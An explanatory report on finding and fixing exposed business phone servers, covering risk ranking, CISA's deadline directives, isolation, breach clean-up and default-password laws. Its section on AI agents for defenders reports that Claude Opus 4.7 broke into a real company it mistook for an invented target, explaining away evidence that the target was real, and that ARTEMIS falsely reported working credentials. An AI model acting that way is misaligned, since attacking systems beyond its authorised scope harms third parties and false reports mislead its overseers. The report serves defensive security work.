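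Guessing the product and version from outside is unreliable, as errors in internet scans show. The owner can log in and read the version from the settings page, or ask the contractor for it. It helps to record the software inside a phone system as well as the brand on the box, because a warning about FreeSWITCH may not list the brands that include it.

A person with authority over the server can check for a factory password without a guessing tool, by trying the manual's password once and changing it if it works. Repeated attempts could lock the technicians out. If the contractor owns the equipment, the tester needs its permission too. The association should also ask whether the contractor uses one password for all its customers, because a shared password can open two hundred other phone servers even if it isn't in any manual.

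Getting permission for a scan can take longer than the scan itself. Several organisations in the NCSC trials, mostly larger ones, required security approval or a change board's decision before a product could scan them. The NCSC found it easier to get vendors to offer free trials than to get organisations to accept them. It points out that anyone on the internet can already scan these machines without asking. Several vendors said they also needed to send a harmless version of an attack to get accurate results. Caution makes more sense for these tests, because an old phone server might well crash when it receives an unusual request.

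After a fix, somebody has to check it from a connection outside the organisation, because a page that the firewall hides from the internet may still open at every desk in the office. The check has to be repeated, since a technician may reopen the page at the next fault and forget to close it. A lack of warnings doesn't show that the page is closed. CISA's guidance on exposed management pages, *BOD 23-02*, says that agencies receive no message when its scans find nothing, so the owner can't tell a clean result from a scan that never reached the phone server.

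### What severity, forecasts and attack lists leave out

An owner who finds thirty problems needs to know which to fix first. Three public measures can help, and each answers a different question.

| Measure | What it estimates or records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe a flaw could be | Whether attackers are interested in it |
| EPSS | The chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days | Whether they will attack this particular server |
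| KEV catalogue | Whether CISA knows of real attacks | Attacks CISA hasn't learned of, and flaws it hasn't listed |

EPSS is a forecast, so a flaw's score can rise before CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue, which gives firmer information but later. A score of 0.4 means a 40% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw somewhere in the world. For an obscure phone server, a low score could mean that the flaw is hard to exploit, or only that few organisations own the product and sensors are unlikely to detect an attack. EPSS and the KEV catalogue cover only flaws with a CVE number, but a maker or researcher can calculate a CVSS score for a flaw without one.

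Scanning products add their own ratings, which varied considerably in the NCSC trials. The NCSC suggests that commercial incentives are partly responsible. Customers tend to act only on findings marked serious, and a product that reports many of them appears worth its price. Some vendors dismissed their competitors' risk scores as "snake oil". The NCSC also warns that relying on CVSS can inflate the apparent risk.

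The owner has to add some local facts: whether a stranger can reach the machine, which passwords and keys it stores, what those open, and which internal machines it can connect to. SANS, a security-training company, quotes CISA as saying that edge devices interest attackers for much the same reasons, because they reach into the network and link to the systems that manage logins. No public database holds these facts for a particular office, but someone who knows the network can probably write them down for forty machines in a day or two.

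### A phone server and a label printer

Suppose the housing association has two flaws to deal with and time for only one this week. The phone server has an authentication bypass rated 5.3. Anyone on the internet can reach the server, which stores a directory login that can reset staff passwords. The other flaw is rated 9.8 and affects a computer that prints labels in a storeroom. That computer connects only to its printer and holds no passwords.

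A rough estimate of the annual loss is the chance that an attacker reaches the machine, times the chance that the attack then works, times the damage.

| | Phone server | Label computer |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| Chance that an attacker reaches it | 100% | 1% |
| Chance that the attack then works | 30% | 90% |
| Damage | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss | $120,000 | $180 |

An attacker who reaches the label computer is three times as likely to break in as one who reaches the phone server. But attackers are 100 times as likely to reach the phone server, and a break-in there does 20 times as much damage. Although these numbers are invented, the ranking is fairly safe, because the phone server would come first even if the estimate of its expected loss were 100 times too high. The label computer would come first only if a break-in there cost more than $13 million.

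The calculation also gives the value of repairs that leave the software flaw unpatched. If the association replaces the stored login with one that can only look up names, the damage might fall to a $20,000 toll-fraud bill, which would cut the expected loss from $120,000 to $6,000. If it instead takes the server off the internet and reduces an attacker's chance of reaching it to 1%, the expected loss falls to $1,200.

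All of this assumes that the label computer is properly isolated. If it shares a network with the phone server, an intruder who takes over the phone server can attack the label computer next, and the 1% figure is far too low. The phone server would still come first, because the intruder gets in through it.

### The rule behind the three-day deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, is a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to US civilian federal agencies. It sets the deadlines for the Mitel flaws and everything else in the KEV catalogue. Deadlines were previously two or three weeks in most cases and occasionally one or three days, for reasons that runZero, which sells network-inventory software, calls "a little mysterious".

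The new rule uses four yes-or-no questions. Two are whether the machine is publicly exposed and whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue. Another is whether attackers can reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in. The last is whether the flaw gives them total control or complete access to the machine's information, as opposed to something more limited. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all sixteen combinations, which fit into a small grid:

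| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |

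The grid doesn't use CVSS scores, which explains why the Mitel flaw that scored 5.9 got a two-week deadline while two that scored 5.3 got three days. According to Networks Asia, exploiting the 5.9 flaw requires either a random identifier generated by the system or content planted in advance, so CISA presumably judged that attackers couldn't automate this reliably. Under the grid, the three-day deadline for the 5.3 flaws implies that attackers can automate the attack, gain total control, or both.

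IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that the deadlines are set in calendar days. CISA listed the Mitel flaws on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, and the first fixes were due that Saturday.

In the housing association's case, if attackers can automate both attacks and neither flaw is in the KEV catalogue, the exposed phone server gets a 14-day deadline and the isolated label computer gets 60 days. The rule then ranks them in the same order as the estimate of losses. But if CISA learns of attacks on the label computer's flaw anywhere in the world, that computer's deadline drops to three days while the phone server's stays at 14. That order is wrong for a computer connected only to a printer, though it makes more sense for an ordinary office computer that an intruder could reach through the phone server. The grid can't distinguish between these two computers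 because both count as "not exposed".

The grid also lacks a question about stored credentials. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* criticises it for rating one flaw at a time. In its example, agencies could defer a flaw in an exposed web server or one in an internal Windows login system when they rate each alone, yet together the two take an attacker from the internet to control of the directory. Securin sells vulnerability-management services, but its objection is right, and an agency can address it by treating the stated deadlines as maximums.

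Missing data is another problem. According to the directive, CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE, so agencies only have to work out whether the machine is exposed. But VulnCheck, which sells data of this kind, says only 45.8% of CVEs have those answers. Agencies would have to answer the questions themselves for the rest, which seem likely to include CVEs in rare phone products.

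Taking a machine off the internet can extend the deadline for patching it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. For a flaw outside the KEV catalogue that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control, the deadline goes from three days to 60. If the flaw is in the catalogue, the deadline stays at three days with a forensic check, which is sensible because an intruder may have got in before the owner took the machine off the internet.

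The forensic check affects the order of repairs. According to Inside Privacy's summary of its guidance, CISA tells agencies to decide within two hours whether they need a check, collect the evidence before patching, and write a report within 72 hours. Few small organisations have the staff to do all of this. The housing association could at least have someone copy the phone server's logs before the contractor updates and restarts it, because a restart destroys any evidence held in memory.

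### Exposed pages and unsupported devices

An older directive, BOD 23-02, applies even when no flaw has been found. Since June 2023, it has given US agencies 14 days to either take any covered management page off the internet or put it behind a separate system that checks each visitor. An agency that can't meet the deadline has to send CISA a repair plan within the same 14 days.

CISA wants the system that checks access to be separate from the device so that it still works when the device has a flaw. This would have helped in the FreePBX cases, where the login page failed. A firewall rule that admits only the contractor's address protects the phone server even if the server's own login accepts everybody.

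The directive covers routers, switches, firewalls, VPN equipment, proxies, load balancers and the controllers used to manage servers remotely. It doesn't name phone servers, so an agency could comply and still leave a PBX management page open to the internet. Other organisations that adopt the rule should add phone equipment to the list.

The fact sheet that the FBI issued with CISA and the NCSC refers to a third directive, BOD 26-02, for old equipment. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives its timetable. Agencies must update edge devices immediately where this won't break essential functions, and within three months they must record any devices that appear on CISA's list of unsupported models. They have a year to replace devices whose support has already ended, and 18 months for the others they identify. In 2023, when BOD 23-02 was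 new, Paganini, of the news site Security Affairs, reported more than 150 instances of end-of-life software on federal systems, so even agencies under orders had lost track of some of this software.

Contractors aren't directly bound by BOD 26-04 unless their contracts say so, but agencies have to review those contracts. The housing association could write repair deadlines into its next phone contract, so that the contractor is explicitly required to install updates.

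British guidance follows a similar order. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the NCSC expects AI to uncover so many flaws that owners will face a rush of updates. The NCSC advises them to start with equipment at the edge of the network and work inwards. According to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, the NCSC recommends that owners who can't automate updates rank them with SSVC, the question-based method that CISA's grid also uses. NCSC New Zealand also recommends dividing the network into separate parts and disabling unused services and accounts in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*.

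Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set 31 March 2026 as the date for retiring Web Check and Mail Check, two free checking services, because commercial products could do the job. Its *External attack surface management (EASM) buyer's guide* (2025) is meant to help organisations choose one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools*, the guide recommends products that identify what an organisation runs, analyse the risks, and help staff keep track of findings. An owner worried about phone equipment can test a product by giving it the company's domain name and checking whether it finds a phone server the owner already knows about.

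### Evidence that the practice works

The NCSC trials are useful evidence because the agency doesn't sell the products. Participants took down old websites they thought were already gone, and security teams learned of services nobody had told them about. Claims about which product is best at discovery come from the vendors and conflict with each other. One vendor told the NCSC that discovery was "a commodity service now", while another said no competitor did it better.

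The trials can't show whether scanning prevents break-ins, because the participants were volunteers, each trial lasted about a month, and nobody compared the participants' break-ins with those of similar organisations that didn't use a product.

*Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84%*, a UK government press release from February 2026, says that Britain's public-sector scanning service monitors 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness. The 84% refers to faults in domain-name records, where the median time to a fix fell from 50 days to 8. For other flaws, which would presumably include those in a phone server, the median fell from 53 days to 32, or about 40%.

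These times may also understate how long the flaws existed. The release describes the old 50 days as a period in which a weakness could go unnoticed, but according to a note at the end, the count starts when the service alerts the organisation, so it leaves out any time before the alert. Even so, a reduction of 21 days is a substantial improvement. The alerts also came with instructions and follow-up, which may have mattered as much as the scanning. When Yaben and colleagues contacted the owners of medical servers, warnings alone led to only modest repairs.

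CISA says that organisations using its free service typically reduce their "risk and exposure" by 40% within a year. It doesn't explain how it measured this or what happened to similar organisations that hadn't enrolled. Security Boulevard's *CISA Cites Modest Progress in Reducing CVEs* (2023) reports earlier, more specific results. Across about 3,500 enrolled organisations, the average number of known exploited flaws fell by almost 20%, but exploitable services left open to the internet, such as remote desktop, fell by 1% or less.

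The gap between those two results is discouraging. Scan reports seem to have led owners to install patches but hardly ever to close exposed services. One explanation is that most of these services are in use. For a contractor who logs in through a management page, a patch is rarely a lasting inconvenience, but closing the page means finding another way in.

None of these figures measures how many break-ins were prevented. CISA could get much better evidence by enrolling a randomly chosen half of its new applicants a few months before the rest and comparing break-ins between the two groups in the meantime. This would delay help for the second group. BOD 26-04 is too recent to have results, since agencies had until 7 December 2026 to start meeting its deadlines.

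### When the attack is faster than the repair

The November attackers reached the company's directory 32 minutes after the first recorded request. Even after improving, British public bodies take a median of 32 days to fix a flaw. No plausible increase in patching speed will close that gap.

Attacks also begin sooner after a flaw becomes public. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites an estimate from Checkmarx that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days. Checkmarx sells security tools, and its estimate depends heavily on which flaws it counted. But even if the true figure were ten times as long, it would be well below the 43-day median for installing a patch. Heaton also cites Verizon's 2026 study, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue.

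Scanning can't reveal a zero-day before somebody discovers the attack. A scanner that searches by CVE number also misses flaws that have no number, such as those in Mitel's December advisory. A short deadline doesn't solve this either. Three days is realistic only if a patch or another protective measure already exists, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

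An owner can remove exposure without knowing about any particular flaw. The housing association's phone server had been open to the internet for nine years, and an ordinary weekly scan could have found it at any time. If the owner had closed that access years before the attack, the attack's speed would have made no difference.

Suppose a contractor exposes a management page to the internet on a random day, and attackers try a zero-day against it on another random day of the same year. Without scanning, there is a 50% chance that the page is already open when the attack comes. With a weekly scan, the owner finds the page after 3.5 days on average. If closing it takes another 14 days, the page is open for 17.5 days, and the chance that the attack falls in that period is about 17.5 ÷ 365, or 4.8%. This reduces the risk by about nine-tenths, even if the owner knows nothing about the flaw.

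This works less well for functions that have to accept connections from outsiders, such as MiCollab's conferencing component. Closing it would prevent meetings with outsiders, but the owner can still close the management page beside it and reduce what an intruder would gain. Closing a page also doesn't stop someone who breaks into the contractor and uses its connection, so the list of exposed systems should record who has remote access and how they connect.

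### AI agents for defenders

Official advice on defenders' use of AI focuses on finding flaws. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports the NCSC's view that people who know security or the system under review should guide this work and check the results. New Zealand's agency suggests including models in code reviews. There is less guidance on the inventory and ranking work described here, so what follows is mostly inference from how agents performed in attacks and tests.

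AI agents are probably best used for reading. An agent can search years of invoices for forgotten broadband lines, or check contracts to find out who maintains which phone server. It can also read manufacturers' advisories every morning and compare the products and versions with the owner's list. This check would have caught Mitel's December warning, which named the affected versions. Owners have an advantage over attackers because they can give their agent the bills, contracts and settings that an attacker's agent has to guess at.

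Login checks are riskier because some discovery products start from the organisation's name, and names aren't unique. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company because the company shared its name with an invented one. An agent working for a housing association called Riverside could easily test passwords on another Riverside's phone server. A person should confirm who owns each machine before an agent tries any login, and the network should block the agent from every address that isn't on the confirmed list. Written instructions to the agent are weaker protection, because the models in those incidents explained away evidence that their targets were real.

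False alarms matter too, like ARTEMIS's mistaken report that default credentials had worked. A person can verify every such report by hand for forty machines, but a contractor with 4,000 customers would need a more reliable test, such as an ordinary script that checks whether a page requiring a login has opened.

An agent that can log in to every phone server would also be an attractive target for theft. Read-only accounts are enough for checking versions and settings, and the agent doesn't need access to stored passwords. Repairs need more care because a mistaken firewall change can cut off emergency calls. The agent can draft the change, and the contractor can apply it when someone is in the building to check that the phones still work.

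## Protecting equipment that cannot be patched, and rules on default passwords

Suppose the housing association logs in to its phone server and finds that the maker stopped issuing fixes in 2022. A replacement will take eight months to buy and install. Nobody can repair the flaws in the meantime, but the association can make them harder to reach and limit the damage if an attacker reaches them anyway.

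### Keeping strangers away from the server

Taking the server off the internet blocks the first step of an exploit chain. When researchers published flaws in MiCollab in December 2024, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) suggested that owners limit access to trusted addresses or the internal network while they worked out whether they could patch. An owner who cannot patch can keep the same restriction until the server is retired.

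The server can normally still make and receive calls, because the firewall can allow the phone company's traffic and block everything else. But the contractor can't maintain the server remotely, staff can't use the phone app at home, and connections to outside software stop working.

This measure fails if there is a second way in. An old exchange may have a maintenance modem on its own phone line, which an internet scan can't detect and a firewall can't block. An intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop inside the building can also use it to connect to the phone server.

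A contractor who needs access can go through a gateway, a separate machine with its own login. This also breaks the first link in the exploit chain. However, every legitimate user then has an extra login, and the organization has another product to maintain. Some desk phones and phone apps can't fill in a login page, so they may stop working outside the office.

A gateway can have flaws too, as NetScaler's owners have found repeatedly, so it helps only if somebody updates it promptly. It adds little protection if it accepts the same password as the phone server. A proxy that only forwards requests gives much less protection, and the one in the Mitel case didn't stop the attackers. ThreatRoundup warns that Mitel's own border gateway may still expose MiCollab's conferencing component to the internet, a route that owners can overlook and also have to close.

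### Limiting what an intruder gains

Separating the phone server from the internal network blocks a later step in the exploit chain, when the attacker moves from the server to other machines. A firewall lets the server connect only to the few machines it needs, such as the mail server that sends out voicemail. Staff may lose conveniences such as dialling from the customer database. The separation is fiddly to set up in offices where each computer plugs into the back of a desk phone, because one cable then has to carry both networks.

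Network separation tends to weaken over time. Someone adds an exception to fix a fault and never removes it, or a technician's computer connects to both networks and gives an intruder a path between them. A simple check is to plug a laptop into a phone socket every few months and try to open the file server.

The desk phones belong on the same side of the firewall as the phone server. In early 2023 the security company NCC Group tested eight business devices, including two desk phones, for the UK government. NCC Group's *Enterprise Connected Device Vulnerability Assessment* (2024) lists 50 problems. The two phones had 17 of them, including seven of the nine rated high. The more expensive phone had a login bypass, let an intruder run commands with full control, and stored credentials in readable form, potentially including a directory login. The cheaper one had predictable login tokens and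 a remote command line with no password.

Two phones can't represent the whole market, and their makers may have fixed them since. Even so, an owner who isolates only the server could leave directory logins stored on fifty desk phones.

Changing every factory password removes the easiest first step in an exploit chain. It costs almost nothing, provided the contractor gets the new passwords. It is easy to miss one, because a phone system may have separate passwords for its administrator, voicemail, database and desk phones, and a factory reset can restore the old ones. New passwords don't protect against hard-coded credentials or an authentication bypass, so the server still needs the firewall.

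The server's directory account should only be able to look up names, which makes a stolen login much less useful. Staff who used to reset their passwords through the phone system will have to do it elsewhere. On a typical Windows network, even a very limited account can still request data that helps an attacker guess the passwords of service accounts. The Mitel attackers tried this, so service accounts need long, random passwords too.

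It is better still to remove any credential the server doesn't need, so that an intruder can't steal it. The association could delete the directory login and have staff set separate phone passwords, though staff would find this annoying and sometimes choose weak ones. If the server has to keep a credential, the association can rotate it (replace it regularly). This locks out someone who copied the old credential, but an intruder who still controls the server can read the new one.

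These measures work well together. In the earlier estimate, limiting the directory account cut this server's expected loss from $120,000 a year to $6,000. Also taking the server off the internet cuts it to $60 (1% × 30% × $20,000). The real figure would be higher because somebody may undo one of the measures without telling anyone.

Keeping logs on another machine helps the owner notice a break-in and reconstruct it afterwards, although it doesn't break any link in the exploit chain. An intruder who deletes entries on the phone server, as the Mitel attackers did, can't change copies that the server has already sent elsewhere. This requires some storage and somebody's time. If the log machine accepts the same directory login as everything else, the intruder may be able to erase those copies too. The intruder can also stop the copying, so the log machine should raise an alarm when the phone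 server stops sending logs.

### After a break-in

A patch fixes the flaw that let attackers in, but it doesn't by itself remove attackers who are already inside, delete their web shells or cancel the secrets they stole. Mandava and Natarajan (2026), in *Unauthenticated command injection on internet-facing mail servers*, give Microsoft's account of attacks on Zimbra, a mail server. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Zimbra Flaw to Deploy Web Shells and Harvest Authentication Secrets* (2026), the attackers planted web shells, accessed mailbox data and stole secrets that the server uses to check logins.

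Phone servers have the same problem. Dark Reading mentions ransomware groups that used a 2022 flaw in a Mitel phone server to plant web shells and then moved through their victims' networks. In the November 2026 campaign, the second organisation's server had been in contact with the attackers for a week when Mitel published its patch, and installing it wouldn't necessarily have cut that connection.

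The order of the clean-up matters:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Disconnect the server from the network but leave it running. Copy its memory, if somebody knows how, then the disk. ThreatRoundup tells MiCollab owners to copy the disk before they patch, and an update can overwrite the files that show what happened.
2. **Patch.** Otherwise the same attackers, or different ones, can return as soon as the server is back online.
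3. **Look for earlier access.** Search for web shells, new accounts and connections to unfamiliar addresses, starting well before the date of the patch. Check records from other machines as well as the server's own.
4. **Change the credentials.** An intruder with a working web shell could read the new ones, so this comes after the search. ThreatRoundup advises owners who find traces of the Mitel attackers to treat the whole directory as compromised and reset the phone server's account and any vulnerable service accounts.

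The one exception is a stolen login in use at that moment. Staff should disable that account immediately, even if this warns the intruder.

An unsupported server has no patch for the second step, and restoring a backup brings back the flaw and possibly the web shell. The owner should leave the server disconnected and replace it sooner than planned. In the meantime, the phone company can usually divert the main number to a mobile. Losing the phones for a day or more seriously disrupts a small office, which is probably why owners are tempted to install the patch, restart the server and hope that is enough.

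### When to replace it

Isolating a phone server can be a reasonable long-term answer if it only has to place calls. Replacing it is urgent if strangers have to connect to it, as with a conferencing system, if intruders have already broken into it, or if nobody is left who understands the firewall rules around it.

Suppose a new system costs $30,000 and lasts ten years, or $3,000 a year. That is well worth paying to remove an expected loss of $120,000 a year, but not if isolation has already cut the loss to $60. If there is a one-in-five chance that someone reopens the server to the internet and leaves it open all year, the expected loss with the limited directory account is 0.2 × $6,000 + 0.8 × $60, or about $1,250. Security alone still wouldn't justify the purchase, so waiting may be reasonable. But this applies only to owners who have actually isolated the server, and many who delay haven't.

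Hospitals probably have the hardest time replacing old phone systems. Their phones may connect to paging, nurse-call and alarm systems, and somebody has to test each connection before switching off the old exchange. A hospital can't close for a weekend while this happens. Small firms often depend on a contractor and see little reason to replace phones that work. A council may have dozens of sites under different contracts and a budget that it sets a year ahead, so equipment that loses support partway through the year may have to wait for the next budget.

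About 58% of UK businesses require no security or procurement checks when they buy connected devices, according to the UK government's *Call for views on the cyber security of enterprise connected devices*. Without checks, a firm could replace an old phone with a new one that runs old software. NCC Group found outdated software across the devices it tested, including a start-up program more than 15 years old.

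Once the new system works, the owner still has to disable the old server's directory account, close its openings in the firewall, wipe its disk and unplug it. Otherwise the organisation is left with a forgotten phone server that nobody uses.

### British rules for consumer devices

Owners would have less of this work if makers stopped shipping products with shared passwords and supported them for as long as people use them. Britain has had rules on both since 29 April 2024. Under *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Regulations 2023*, a password must be unique to each unit or chosen by the user. Makers can't number passwords in sequence, and they can't derive them from serial numbers without proper encryption.

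The password rule applies once a product has left its factory state, so a device can apparently still ship with a common setup password if the user has to replace it before use. Cryptographic keys don't count as passwords, so the rule wouldn't stop a maker from giving every customer the same private key, the mistake INCIBE described in FreePBX.

Makers must also publish how long they will provide security updates, and they can't shorten that period later. The regulations don't set a minimum, so a short period is legal if the maker publishes it. The UK's NCSC gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

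These rules don't cover most business phone systems. The UK government's *Government response to the call for views on enterprise connected device security*, updated in April 2026, confirms that the law doesn't cover business devices that consumers can't buy. The law may cover a desk phone sold in ordinary shops, but usually not the phone server it connects to. The UK government's guidance for makers, *Regulations*, lists medical devices among the exclusions.

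The government has known about this gap since at least 2025, when it ran a consultation that named internet phones as business devices needing better protection. The consultation mentioned a hacking group that had compromised the phone networks of almost 1,200 organisations, more than half of them British, and proposed a voluntary code requiring unique or user-chosen credentials after setup.

Of the 98 people and organisations that answered a question about legislation, 78% wanted new legal duties for makers. Respondents chose to take part, and a quarter of the organisations in the consultation sold security services, so they aren't a representative sample of British business. The government is still assessing its options and notes that new primary legislation can take several years.

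### European and American rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further because it covers both business and consumer products, including software. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

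These reports go to national incident-response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the duties also apply to organisations that look after open-source software, to the extent that they help develop the product. This matters for phone systems because many contain open-source software.

A report to the authorities does not itself warn the public. ThreatRoundup notes that Mitel's November advisory didn't mention that attackers were exploiting the flaws, even after its last revision. The act requires makers to inform affected users but sets no fixed deadline.

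The act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. A phone server that organisations typically keep for ten years should get updates for longer than the five-year minimum.

California's connected-device law, in force since January 2020, requires makers to include reasonable security features. For a device with a login that works from outside the local network, a maker can comply by giving each unit its own password or making the user set a new one before first use. The law isn't limited to consumer products, so it should cover a phone-server appliance sold in California, but probably not phone software that a customer installs on an ordinary server. Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general,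 can enforce the law, so a firm whose phone server is hacked can't sue the maker under it.

CISA has no such power over manufacturers, so in December 2023 it urged them to stop shipping products with default passwords. Attackers had recently used one to get into control equipment at American water utilities. CISA suggested that manufacturers give each unit its own setup password, use setup passwords that expire after setup, or require someone to be physically present to set up the device.

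| Rule | Covers business phone systems? | Default passwords | Security updates | Effect on equipment already installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulations, 2024 | Only products that consumers can also buy | Bans shared ones after setup | Maker must publish the period; no minimum | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, 2026 and 2027 | Yes | Requires secure default settings | Normally at least five years | Reporting duties only, unless the maker substantially changes the product |
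| California law, 2020 | Devices, but probably not software sold alone | Unique or replaced before first use, for logins from outside | No set period | None |
| CISA's appeal, 2023 | Yes, but voluntary | Asks makers to end them | Not its subject | None |

### Why installed equipment is mostly untouched

These laws mostly regulate what makers sell from a certain date. A maker can't easily change the password on a server it sold in 2017 and has no connection to, and a company that no longer exists can't issue updates or report attacks. Owners therefore remain responsible for nearly all equipment already in use.

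Organisations also replace phone servers slowly. If they replace a tenth of them each year, and every new one meets the European rules from December 2027, about half of those in use in December 2032 will still predate the rules, probably including the most neglected.

It is too early to measure the British law's effect well. The UK government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* describes a survey of makers' compliance, but according to the accompanying technical report (UK government (2024)), the fieldwork took place between January and March 2024. That was before the rules came into force, so the survey can serve only as a baseline. The first official review isn't due until April 2029.

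Botnets such as Dysphoria were still spreading through default passwords in 2026, but they also infect older devices and devices in other countries, so their spread doesn't show that the law has failed. A fairer test would compare how many British devices made before and after April 2024 accept a shared password. Researchers can run this test on devices they buy, but the Computer Misuse Act kept NCC Group from trying it on storage devices already in use.
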